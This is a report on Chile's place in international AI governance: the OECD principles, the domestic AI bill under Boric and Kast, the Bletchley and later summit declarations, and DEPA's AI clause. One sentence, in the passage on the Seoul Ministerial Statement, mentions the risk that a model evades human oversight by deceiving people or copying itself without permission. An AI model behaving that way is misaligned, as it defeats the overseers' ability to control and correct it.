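# Chile's position in international AI governance: the OECD, Bletchley, DEPA and the United Nations

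## What has Chile signed, and what do the OECD principles ask of it?

Governments began writing international texts on artificial intelligence in 2019, and Chile has joined most of the main ones. In date order they are:

| Text | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, revised 2024 | Non-binding instrument |
| Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), founded with New Zealand and Singapore | Signed 2020 | Treaty |
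| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | Non-binding instrument |
| Santiago Declaration, on ethical AI in Latin America and the Caribbean | October 2023 | Non-binding instrument |
| Bletchley Declaration, on the risks of the most advanced AI | November 2023 | Non-binding instrument |

A treaty binds the state in international law. A non-binding instrument is a declaration or recommendation that states a political commitment but creates no legally enforceable duty, so a government that ignores it risks at most its reputation. The distinction is less sharp than the table suggests, because treaties can also contain weak commitments. DEPA's article on AI, for example, is a best-endeavour clause, which says each party "shall endeavour" to act and so requires effort but not a result. None of the five texts obliges Chile to pass an AI law.

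Three parts of the Chilean government deal with these texts. The science ministry runs domestic AI policy, and its officials often travel for that work; its minister attended the UN's forum on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. The foreign ministry handles the United Nations and most declarations. The undersecretariat for international economic relations, which is part of the foreign ministry, handles trade agreements such as DEPA.

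On 11 March 2026 José Antonio Kast, a conservative, succeeded the left-wing president Gabriel Boric. Chile's signatures remained in effect because they commit the state, not the president. Kast's government was free to change Boric's plans for domestic law, and has spent much of 2026 rewriting them.

### The OECD AI Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a club of mostly rich democracies that Chile joined in 2010. Its governing Council, meeting at the level of ministers, adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019. All 36 members of the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Chile came in as one of the 36, through its seat on the Council and without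 any ratification by Congress. (Chilean policy documents describe this as adhering to the recommendations of the OECD's "AI Council". There is no such body. The Council is the OECD's general one, and AI is the subject.)

The Council can issue two main kinds of act. A Decision is legally binding on every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation is not, though it carries what the OECD calls an expectation that adherents "will do their best to implement" it. The AI text is a Recommendation, and it has two halves. The first contains five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in building, deploying or running an AI system:

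1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should serve people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality and protecting natural environments.
2. Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. Fairness and privacy come under this heading, as do non-discrimination and labour rights, and it calls for safeguards such as human oversight.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work. Where feasible, they should get plain information on the data and logic behind an output, and anyone it harms should have enough information to challenge it.
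4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire one that misbehaves.
5. Accountability. Actors answer for how their systems function, keep datasets and decisions traceable, and manage risk at every phase of a system's life.

The second half addresses governments, which should fund AI research and encourage private investment in it. They should foster the data, computing power and connectivity that AI needs. They should keep policy agile by providing controlled environments for testing new systems and by setting rules that aim at outcomes, and they should review existing regulation so that it encourages innovation and competition. They should also train people, support workers whom AI displaces, and co-operate across borders, including on technical standards and comparable statistics.

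Almost every verb in both halves follows "should", and qualifiers such as "as appropriate" or "consistent with the state of the art" soften many of them. It would be hard to show that a country had broken this text, or even to say what would count as breaking it, since none of the ten provisions calls for an AI statute, a classification of systems by risk or a regulator. The absence of these measures matters a good deal to the argument now under way in Santiago.

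The Council has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, chiefly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. The larger revision came on 3 May 2024, about five years after the Council adopted the Recommendation. It added misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, deliberate and accidental misuse, an explicit reference to environmental sustainability, and a provision on overriding and safely decommissioning a system that causes undue harm. The Council also expanded the text on traceability and risk management and moved it under accountability. It put more emphasis on governments making their rules work together, because so many countries had started writing their own.

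Adherents face little follow-up. An OECD committee must report to the Council on how they are implementing the Recommendation, next by May 2029 and then at least every ten years, but the Recommendation provides for no sanctions and no verdicts on individual countries. The first such report, which the OECD (2024) put before ministers alongside the revision, also collected adherents' views on the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI. It found the Recommendation useful and in need of an update, which is unsurprising because the committee was assessing its own text.

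Between reports, the OECD keeps a public database of national AI policies, to which governments contribute. It lists Chile's AI bill as *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026). Chile's national contact point added the entry on 30 April 2026, and an OECD analyst updated it in May. The entry dates the bill to April 2023 and describes it as a law that classifies systems by risk, but does not indicate that the government in office wanted to replace it.

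The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments founded in 2020, merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. Chile had not been a member, but the merger put OECD members and the partnership's existing members on an equal footing, which should make Chile a participant as an OECD member. It is less clear how active Chile has been.

### The national AI policy

Chile began work on a national AI policy in 2019, the same year it adhered to the OECD principles. A Senate committee convened experts, two public consultations followed, and a decree of 20 September 2021 approved the ten-year policy. Its three strands are enabling factors, development and adoption, and governance and ethics.

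Boric's government updated the national AI policy in 2024, mostly in its third strand. The text is in the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025), a decree signed in April 2024 but not published in the official gazette until January 2025. More than 300 people took part in preparatory workshops that used a UNESCO method for assessing a country's readiness, and 640 answered an online consultation. Aisén Etcheverry, then science minister, presented the new version at the presidential palace on 7 May 2024. According to Marca Chile's *With more than 100 actions committed to by 2026* (2024), the accompanying plan had 177 actions across 14 ministries, a hundred of them due by 2026, before Boric left office.

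The OECD's influence is clearest on the update's first page, where the ministry adopts the OECD definition of an AI system and quotes it in full. It also shows in a new strand on international coordination, in which Chile commits to taking part in global debates, studying the principles that result and aligning its own policies with them. This is the closest any passage in Chilean policy comes to treating non-binding texts as a source of domestic rules.

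The update also draws on the European Union's AI Act. Its seven ethical guidelines, which range from human control through privacy and data governance to accountability, follow a list in the Act's preamble almost word for word. They overlap heavily with the OECD principles and do not contradict them. The borrowing shows that Chilean officials were looking to the EU in early 2024, and the bill they were drafting at the time also followed the EU's approach.

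### The AI bill

That bill went to Congress on the day Etcheverry presented the policy. Deputies had already filed their own motion in April 2023, and the Chamber of Deputies merged the two. *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a ministry-era slide deck, lists the bill's sources as principles agreed at UNESCO and the OECD, and European rules.

The definition of AI makes a small worked example of how a principle travels. Boric's covering message, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), opens with one. Set beside the OECD's, it looks like this (the Spanish in translation):

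| Element | OECD definition | Boric's message |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | "a machine-based system" | "a set of machine-based systems" |
| Purpose | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Absent |
| What it does | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Systems that "infer" output information from input information |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | The same four, in the same order |
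| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "capable of influencing physical or virtual spaces" |
| Variation | Differing "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Absent |

The OECD added the word "content" to its definition in November 2023 to cover generative AI, so the Chilean drafters were working from that version or from the EU's definition, which copies it. The *OECD AI Principles overview* lists the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among those that use the OECD wording.

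A definition this wide does little harm in a recommendation. In a statute that attaches fines to it, the width starts to bite, and witnesses told the Chamber so. Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a study from the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, collect the complaints: the definition puts very different systems under one set of rules, regulating some too much and others too little, while the categories of "unacceptable" and "high" risk are too broad. (Amazon was among those making the second point, and has an interest.)

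The core of the bill is its four categories of AI system, which CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) lists as unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk and no evident risk. The more harm a system can do, the more duties its developers and users would have. The bill would ban systems in the top category, which covers social scoring, manipulation that causes harm and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places. Systems used in education, employment, health and policing would face strict limits. A supervisory body would audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM (an inflation-indexed unit), or about US$1.4 million at early December 2026 rates.

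The bill began with 32 permanent articles and the sponsorship of 11 ministries. In the Chamber, the committee heard more than 35 witnesses and the government amended its own text five times. The version that reached the Senate in 2025 had 18 articles. Amunátegui and colleagues still thought the design was wrong. They argued that it ignores how foundation models (large general-purpose systems that can be used for almost anything) work, and so cannot sensibly classify risk by function in advance. They also doubted that a small country with weaker data-protection institutions could run a European system. They proposed replacing the risk categories with sector-by-sector rules and general technical standards. They published this in December 2025, three months before Kast took office, so the objection to risk tiers is not simply partisan.

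### What the Kast government wants

Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, has been blunter. In late August 2026, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that she considered Boric's bill "incongruente" and would replace the whole text within days, modelling the new one on the United States and Singapore instead of Europe. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) added that the new version would have no risk categories and would allow testing and experimentation at every level. In Gómez's interview *Ximena Lincolao* (2026), the minister called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma, conceded that AI will raise unemployment, and expressed confidence in retraining.

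A delay that was supposed to last days lasted three months. By early November the finance ministry, the ministry that manages the government's business in Congress, and the president's advisers had raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to the minister's draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). The fiscal objection concerned a plan to let technology firms write off 100% of their investment through accelerated depreciation. The Senate's science committee got tired of waiting and voted unanimously in November to approve the idea of legislating, using the old European-style text. It set 4 December as the preliminary deadline for amendments.

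The government filed the substitute that day. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes it as an enabling framework law. Companies could develop and use AI without prior authorisation, and penalties would come from existing general and sectoral laws. The substitute focuses strongly on the state. It leaves tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works for later debate, so the finance ministry seems to have prevailed, at least for now.

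As of early December 2026, Chile has no AI law. A bill is in the Senate, and a government amendment would replace nearly all of it. If the Senate accepts the amendment, the text must return to the Chamber, which passed a quite different version, and a joint committee would have to settle any disagreement.

The substitute probably would not put Chile at odds with the OECD, because the principles do not prescribe either approach. Lincolao can point to the half of the Recommendation addressed to governments, which calls for agile policy, controlled testing and flexible, outcome-based rules. Defenders of Boric's bill can point to the half on human rights, traceability and the chance to challenge a harmful decision. Both readings are correct. The harder test for the new text is whether sectoral laws will give someone harmed by an AI system a way to find out and object. The experts consulted for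 *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) described the challenge in similar terms, as cutting bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

### Rules and rankings

Chile currently does poorly on that test. It has laws on cybercrime, cybersecurity and personal data, and a 2023 circular on how public bodies should use AI tools. But as Arturo Jaime Corte Herrera argued in El Mostrador's *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026), it has no common rule requiring anyone to evaluate and audit high-risk systems, or to tell people when one has influenced a public decision. This is an opinion column, but the state of the bill supports its claim. The gap concerns the OECD's third and fifth principles, which cover transparency and accountability. Seven years after adhering, Chile has made these policy goals for AI, but they are not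 legal duties outside particular sectors.

Chile's regional standing is evidence on the other side. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* that in October 2026 Chile came first in the Latin American AI Index for the fourth year running, with 71.4 points, ahead of Brazil and Uruguay. The ranking is good evidence of progress on what the OECD recommends to governments, such as research, skills and infrastructure, but much weaker evidence on the five principles for AI actors. Chile's own National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) also produces the index, together with the UN's economic commission for the region. An earlier edition counted the national policy and Chile's role in setting international standards among the country's strengths, so a country can earn credit in the index for the commitment itself.

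However, the 2026 edition also finds wide gaps in infrastructure, research and adoption compared with countries in Europe and Asia, and warns that AI strategies are advancing faster than their funding. That warning is probably more useful to Chile than the ranking, because its action plan has 177 items, with a hundred due in the year the presidency changed hands.

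## What did Chile agree to at Bletchley and the summits around it?

Chile endorsed two declarations on AI within ten days in 2023. The first came from a meeting it hosted in Santiago, where Latin American and Caribbean governments discussed ethics and their own weak position in global talks. The second came from a British summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of the most powerful AI systems. Chile also endorsed a text at each of the three summits that followed Bletchley.

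### The Santiago Declaration

Ministers and senior officials met in Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023 at the invitation of Chile's science ministry, with support from UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank. Twenty countries signed the resulting declaration. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post by the government's investment agency, lists them: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, St Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela.

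In remarks that La Región Hoy reported on the opening day, Etcheverry, then science minister, said that the OECD, the UN and UNESCO were already debating AI and that Latin America had a lot to contribute. The minister wanted the region to agree on a common vision and have someone represent it in those debates, "ojalá desde Chile" (hopefully from Chile). That role would also raise Chile's standing in the region.

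The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) of the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe draws heavily on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The ministers warned that AI without safeguards can reinforce discrimination and widen the gaps within and between countries. They endorsed many principles, including privacy, human oversight and explainability, and gave priority to monitoring AI's effects on workers. They agreed to start analysing whether they need new legal frameworks but did not commit to passing any.

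The passages on culture are more distinctive. The ministers called it urgent to build the region's cultures into the AI made for it. They wanted its people to take part in research and development, and objected to them only supplying raw data and low-value manual labelling. They also complained that developing countries had little or no presence in global technology governance, and proposed coordinating positions to change this.

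To that end, they created a working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region. They chose Chile to lead it and asked for a first meeting by mid-2024.

The group survived, but mentions of the council seem to have stopped. According to MinCiencia's *Traspaso de Gobierno*, the science ministry's report to the incoming Kast government, governments meeting in Montevideo in 2024 made the group permanent, approved a 2024–25 roadmap and agreed to hold annual ministerial summits. The organisers then postponed the third summit, due in the Dominican Republic in October 2025, to early 2026. It took place in June 2026 and produced a Santo Domingo Declaration, according to Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a joint position paper by civil society groups and universities. The ministry's chapter on the group recommends consolidating it as a permanent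 body, although the Montevideo meeting had supposedly done so already, and does not mention the council.

On culture, there is at least LatamGPT, a language model project led by CENIA, the national AI centre. The model was trained on 18 terabytes of Spanish, Portuguese and English material, and the project has more than 50 technical partnerships in 15 countries. It grew out of a CENIA proposal rather than the working group, but it serves the same purpose.

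### The Bletchley Declaration

The British summit opened on 1 November, eight days after the Santiago meeting closed. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Chile among the countries "represented", along with 27 others and the European Union. Brazil is the only other Latin American country on the list. The list names no delegates and carries no signatures, although the British science department told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that 28 governments had signed.

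The declaration covers frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, plus some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. The models that meet this definition change as the technology advances, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now.

The governments warned that people might misuse frontier models on purpose, or that developers might fail to keep them in line with human intent. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They reasoned in part that the dangers are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

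The governments agreed that everyone involved with AI has a part in making it safe, but that developers of frontier systems have a "particularly strong responsibility", above all for unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems. Developers are to meet this responsibility mainly through safety testing and evaluations. The governments also encouraged companies, but did not require them, to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

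The countries set themselves a two-part agenda. They would identify the risks they share and build a common body of scientific evidence about them, and each would develop its own risk-based policy approach, including tools for safety testing and expertise inside government. They accepted that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and left each country to classify AI by risk where appropriate. Boric's AI bill, which has four risk categories, fits these terms easily. Kast's substitute, which drops the categories, probably fits too, though less comfortably.

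The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that several participants suggested voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. It also records a suggestion that developers should sometimes have to prove a model safe before deploying it. The summit left both ideas for later meetings.

The Santiago and Bletchley declarations focused on different risks and looked to different actors to address them. The Santiago ministers were worried about bias, jobs and dependence on foreign systems, and they looked mainly to the state to act. They did not mention frontier models or catastrophe. The Bletchley declaration focused on what future models might be able to do and placed the main burden on a handful of companies, none of them Chilean.

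The Bletchley Declaration partly overlaps with the Santiago Declaration. The governments at Bletchley also acknowledged bias, privacy and the digital divide, and backed help for developing countries to build AI capacity. The chair's summary lists the "recently agreed Santiago Declaration" among several regional and national initiatives that participants raised. Nothing in either declaration prevented Chile from supporting both.

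### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Later summits produced several texts, and Chile is on some of the lists and not others:

| Text | Who is on it | Chile? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Yes |
| Bletchley session on safety testing, November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and AI companies | No |
| Seoul Declaration and its annex on safety science, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
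| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes |

Chile is the only Latin American country on all four of the longer lists. Brazil is missing from Seoul and Mexico from Bletchley.

The two shorter lists contain the same governments: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. On the second day at Bletchley, these governments met the leading AI companies to discuss testing new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). At Seoul their leaders adopted their own declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).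 They also adopted an annex on scientific cooperation, published by the UK government as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Most of the group are large economies, but Singapore, Chile's partner in DEPA, is not, so size alone does not explain Chile's absence.

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which Chile joined, is more specific about danger than the other three texts. Ministers described two kinds of severe risk, that a model might help a non-state group acquire chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

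They also planned to share test data and good practice through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", which allowed countries without an institute to take part. They recognised that testing methods need to account for cultural and linguistic diversity. Chile might naturally have asked for this after Santiago, though India, Indonesia or Kenya could just as easily have done so.

Chile signed the Paris statement, which contains no thresholds (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The statement praises Bletchley and Seoul and promises more work on transparency and the integrity of information, but most of it covers access, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The signatories also reaffirmed a commitment to start a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel at the UN. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that the summit had sidelined AI risk and that the United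 States and the United Kingdom had not signed.

Chile's minister was also scheduled to speak in Paris on 11 February about a Franco-Chilean AI centre and building AI in the public interest, according to the ENS-PSL conference page *Aisen Etcheverry* (2025).

The New Delhi summit took place in Boric's last weeks in office. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements at the close, including those of the United States and China. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92, with Chile at number 14. The declaration covers topics including affordable access to AI, skills, science and energy efficiency. In it, governments mostly "take note" of voluntary charters and platforms. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic harm.

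By 2026, the summits had taken up much of what the Santiago ministers had asked for, especially wider access and AI that suits local needs. Chile deserves little credit for the change, since India and France set the agendas. The region's governments also did not act together, as only two of the twenty Santiago signatories attended Bletchley, four signed in Paris, and ten endorsed the New Delhi text.

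### What the declarations are worth to Chile

Critics usually complain that these texts are not binding. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticised Bletchley for a lack of steps towards regulation, and Fortune found that the New Delhi summit produced more investment than binding commitments. The missing thresholds are good evidence for this view, because ministers set a target date for them and the statement due then did not mention them.

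The complaint has more force for Chile, which has no frontier developer to supervise. The Seoul ministers, for example, saw a role for themselves in promoting outside evaluations of models "developed in our jurisdictions", but Chile has no such models. However, they also accepted a role in managing the risks of frontier models deployed and used in their countries, which applies to Chile because foreign models are sold there.

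Defenders can reply that signing requires little of a country and gives it access to shared science. All the countries at Bletchley welcomed a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and now called the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government promised the writers an advisory panel with representatives from participating countries, which entitled Chile to a place. Chile cannot examine frontier models itself, so it benefits from the main international summary of the evidence and from having a say in it.

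The second part of the reply is that attendance earns a country a seat in later talks. Chile did keep its seat, but only in the larger group. The eleven governments on the shorter lists took up testing and safety science among themselves. By New Delhi, the longer list had grown to include Iran, Myanmar and Russia, so being on it no longer distinguished a country.

Joining the smaller group would probably require some technical capacity, and Chile has little to offer. It does not appear to have any body that tests frontier models. Its nearest equivalent is a laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, a private university in Santiago. The laboratory keeps a public register of 117 automated or semi-automated systems used across the state, according to MinCiencia, which sponsors the project. It also offers tools for measuring bias and assessing a system's impact. The state's social security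 institute has used the project's tools to document and evaluate systems that help manage benefits. This work is closer to what the Santiago ministers had in mind than to checking whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon.

Civil society groups in the region want governments to go further. In June 2026 the Globethics paper, from 30 organisations, called for binding international instruments and for international cooperation to fund independent capacity to audit and evaluate AI systems. The second request looks more achievable for Chile, which could build on its existing tools without waiting for a treaty.

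## What does the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement require on AI?

DEPA is the only treaty among the five AI texts Chile has joined, so it is the only one that gives Chile a binding duty on AI. Chile must try to promote frameworks for responsible AI and, when it adopts one, try to consider international principles. Almost any AI law would satisfy this duty, and Chile can probably satisfy it without a law.

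### Origins and membership

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore launched talks on the agreement in May 2019, when Asia-Pacific trade ministers met in Viña del Mar, and finished them in January 2020, according to a timeline from APEC, the regional economic forum. They signed it electronically on 11 June 2020. It entered into force for New Zealand and Singapore on 7 January 2021 and for Chile on 23 November that year, according to *DEPA text and resources*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

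All three countries had already signed the CPTPP, a large Pacific trade pact with a chapter on electronic commerce, although it did not enter into force for Chile until February 2023. Watanabe (渡辺, 2024), in *デジタル経済連携協定（DEPA）の意義に関する一考察*, a Japanese discussion paper on DEPA's significance, searched government documents for the reasons they wrote a second set of rules. Singapore wanted to cut the costs its companies face when every country has its own digital rules. New Zealand wanted to cover subjects the CPTPP leaves out and to have a model it could take into talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It also argued that fragmented rules hurt small exporters most. SUBREI, the Chilean undersecretariat that handles trade agreements, gives a more political reason in *What is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement?*, describing the negotiations as a chance to lead and to write rules that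 reflect the concerns of developing economies.

The treaty has 16 modules, each on one theme. Some analysts think the founders designed it this way so that other countries could copy individual modules into their own agreements. Module 8, on emerging technologies, covers AI alongside financial technology, government procurement and competition policy.

South Korea joined DEPA in May 2024 and Costa Rica in September 2026. *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*, from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, lists eight more applicants: China, Canada, Peru, the United Arab Emirates, El Salvador, Ukraine, Uruguay and Thailand. Peru is probably the closest to joining, since it largely concluded its talks in January 2026. Accession is slow. Costa Rica applied in December 2022 and joined almost four years later.

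### Article 8.2, paragraph by paragraph

The AI article has four short paragraphs, which read as follows in the text published as Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*:

| Paragraph | What the parties do | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "recognise" | The use of AI is increasingly widespread in the digital economy |
| 2 | "recognise" and "acknowledge" | Ethical and governance frameworks for AI are important, and there are benefits in mutual understanding and, ultimately, international alignment |
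| 3 | "shall endeavour to promote" | The adoption of frameworks that support trusted, safe and responsible use of AI |
| 4 | "shall endeavour to take into consideration" | Internationally recognised principles or guidelines, when adopting such frameworks |

The first two paragraphs create no duties. They record an opinion the parties share, which a tribunal could use to interpret the other two paragraphs. The article's most ambitious idea, that national frameworks should eventually be aligned, appears only in paragraph 2, where the parties agree that this would be beneficial.

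Paragraph 3 is a best-endeavour clause that requires the parties only to try to promote the adoption of "AI Governance Frameworks", not to adopt them. The treaty does not say that a framework must be a law, so Singapore's voluntary guidance for companies counts, and Chile's national AI policy very likely does too. The treaty does not define AI.

Paragraph 4 applies only when a party adopts a framework. The party should then consider principles such as the OECD's, but it need not comply with them. A government that considered the OECD principles and decided not to follow them would still have met the provision. The paragraph names four principles: explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values. All four come from the headings of two of the 2019 OECD principles, which were eight months old when the negotiators finished. The list leaves out accountability and robustness, but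 the word "including" shows that it is not exhaustive. Because the paragraph does not name a particular text, it also covers later versions, such as the OECD's 2024 revision, without an amendment to DEPA.

The negotiators used firmer wording elsewhere in the agreement. On personal data, Article 4.2 says that each party "shall adopt or maintain a legal framework". Watanabe considers the AI article more concrete than the rest of Module 8 because it describes what a framework should take into account. That is fair as to content, but the article on financial technology says the parties "shall promote cooperation", which is stronger wording than anything in the AI article.

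The treaty's scope narrows the duty further. DEPA covers measures that affect digital trade, but it excludes services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority, most government procurement, information the state holds, and financial services other than electronic payments. Rules on how banks use AI to score borrowers therefore fall largely outside it, as do rules on how Chilean ministries use AI, even though the state is the main focus of the Kast government's substitute bill.

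### Could another country bring a case?

Any party can start a dispute over the AI article under Module 14, which covers disagreements about the treaty's interpretation and failures to carry out an obligation. Annex 14-A of the original treaty exempted four other articles, covering discrimination against digital products, cryptography, cross-border data transfers and the location of servers. For a few years, a party could therefore take the soft clause on AI to arbitration but not the strict-sounding ones on data.

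The parties removed the exemption in a protocol signed in July 2023. The protocol turns the four articles into full obligations and leaves Article 8.2 unchanged. *Aprobación de la adhesión de la República de Costa Rica al Acuerdo* (2025), the bill by which Costa Rica's government sought approval to join, reproduces the protocol in Spanish. The protocol took effect in March 2024, and the treaty register entry *Protocol to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, lists Chile among the countries that ratified it.

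A complaint against Chile would begin with consultations. If these failed, the other country could ask for a three-member tribunal 60 days after requesting them. The tribunal would normally have 150 days to produce an initial report and another 30 to produce the final one. If Chile lost, it would have to correct the problem "whenever possible". If it failed to do so, the two sides would negotiate compensation, and the complaining country could eventually suspend trade benefits of equivalent value. A tribunal cannot review a proposed measure, so the bill now in the Senate cannot go to arbitration, although another party could ask for consultations about it.

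Such a case would be very hard to win. A country complaining that Chile had done too little would need to show a lack of effort, and Chile could point to a national policy, several public consultations and years of work on a bill. A complaint that Chile had adopted the wrong kind of framework would be no easier to win, because paragraph 4 only requires Chile to try to consider international principles. The message that accompanied Boric's bill, with its borrowed definition of AI, would be good evidence that Chile had done so. The tribunal also cannot add to the parties' obligations, and the preamble affirms their right to regulate.

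Even a party that won its claim would gain little, because it could suspend benefits only in proportion to its loss, and the loss from another party's failure to promote a framework is hard to measure. A claim might succeed against a government that refused on principle to have any AI framework or to consider any international guidance, but neither side of the Chilean debate proposes that.

### If Chile's law differed sharply from Singapore's

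Singapore relies mainly on voluntary guidance, in particular its Model AI Governance Framework. If Chile's Congress passed a law close to Boric's original bill, with banned uses, audits of high-risk systems and large fines, a Singaporean company that sells recruitment software in Santiago would face duties it does not have at home.

Article 8.2 would require little more of Chile than an effort to consider international principles while drafting its AI law. It does not require Chile to copy Singapore's approach, accept its certificates or exempt its companies, and Singapore could not use it to block the law. Chile could not use the article to make Singapore legislate either.

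Module 13, on transparency, would help the company more. It requires Chile to publish its laws promptly and, when possible, to publish proposals in advance and give interested people and the other parties a reasonable chance to comment. Chile would also have to answer any questions from Singapore about the law.

Some features of a law could still cause trouble under other parts of DEPA:

| Feature of the Chilean law | Relevant article | Likely result |
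|---|---|---|
| AI companies must use servers located in Chile | 4.4 | Breach, unless Chile has a legitimate policy objective, does not discriminate unfairly and restricts no more than it needs to |
| Companies may not send personal data abroad to train models | 4.3 | The same test |
| Foreign software needs an audit that similar Chilean software does not | 3.3 | Probably a breach |
| Auditors may demand a system's source code | None | DEPA allows it, but the CPTPP, which also binds Chile, restricts such demands |

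The provisions in the first three rows became enforceable under DEPA only in March 2024. They matter more to anyone drafting an AI law than Article 8.2 does.

They have also attracted the opposite criticism, that trade rules are too strong. Watanabe cites the American Economic Liberties Project, a US campaign group, which says similar clauses in North America's trade agreement could obstruct laws on privacy and AI. Such critics do not trust the exceptions for public policy, because governments have rarely won WTO cases using comparable ones. Watanabe replies that the record understates how much the exceptions protect, because only the most doubtful measures reach a WTO panel, and believes that AI regulation would qualify. That seems right for safety testing or transparency rules, but a blanket requirement to keep data in Chile would be harder to defend.

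The Kast government's substitute bill, modelled partly on Singapore's approach, would bring Chile and Singapore closer together. Paragraph 2 encourages this, but Chile would gain no benefit under the article, since both versions of the bill comply with it.

### AI clauses in other trade agreements

DEPA was an early example of a trade agreement that covers AI, but it is no longer unusual. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) counted 14 trade agreements in the Asia-Pacific that mentioned AI as of January 2025. Nine, including DEPA, had provisions specifically on AI, and the other five only mentioned it as part of broader cooperation. Singapore has been especially active, and its separate digital agreements with Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea also aim to encourage cooperation on AI.

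*Evolution of Digital Trade Law*, a study based on a large dataset of trade agreements, finds that negotiators have moved into topics beyond conventional digital trade, and that the commitments there have "limited legal enforceability". Article 8.2 fits that description because its wording is weak, although disputes over it can formally go to arbitration.

Khorana and Mahate's "Agreement AI Index" measures how broad and deep the AI-relevant rules are in 16 agreements involving 50 countries. Its five areas are data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government, the location of computing, and domestic data infrastructure. None of these is AI governance in DEPA's sense. An agreement could score well on such an index without mentioning ethics or safety, and a country could improve its score by tightening its data rules without changing its AI clause. It makes more sense to separate specific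 AI provisions from the data provisions that AI depends on, as Li and Tanita do when they compare the two in *AI-Related Disciplines*.

### What the parties have done since 2021

The treaty set up a joint committee of government representatives, which decides by consensus. At each meeting, every party has to report on its plans and progress in implementing the agreement.

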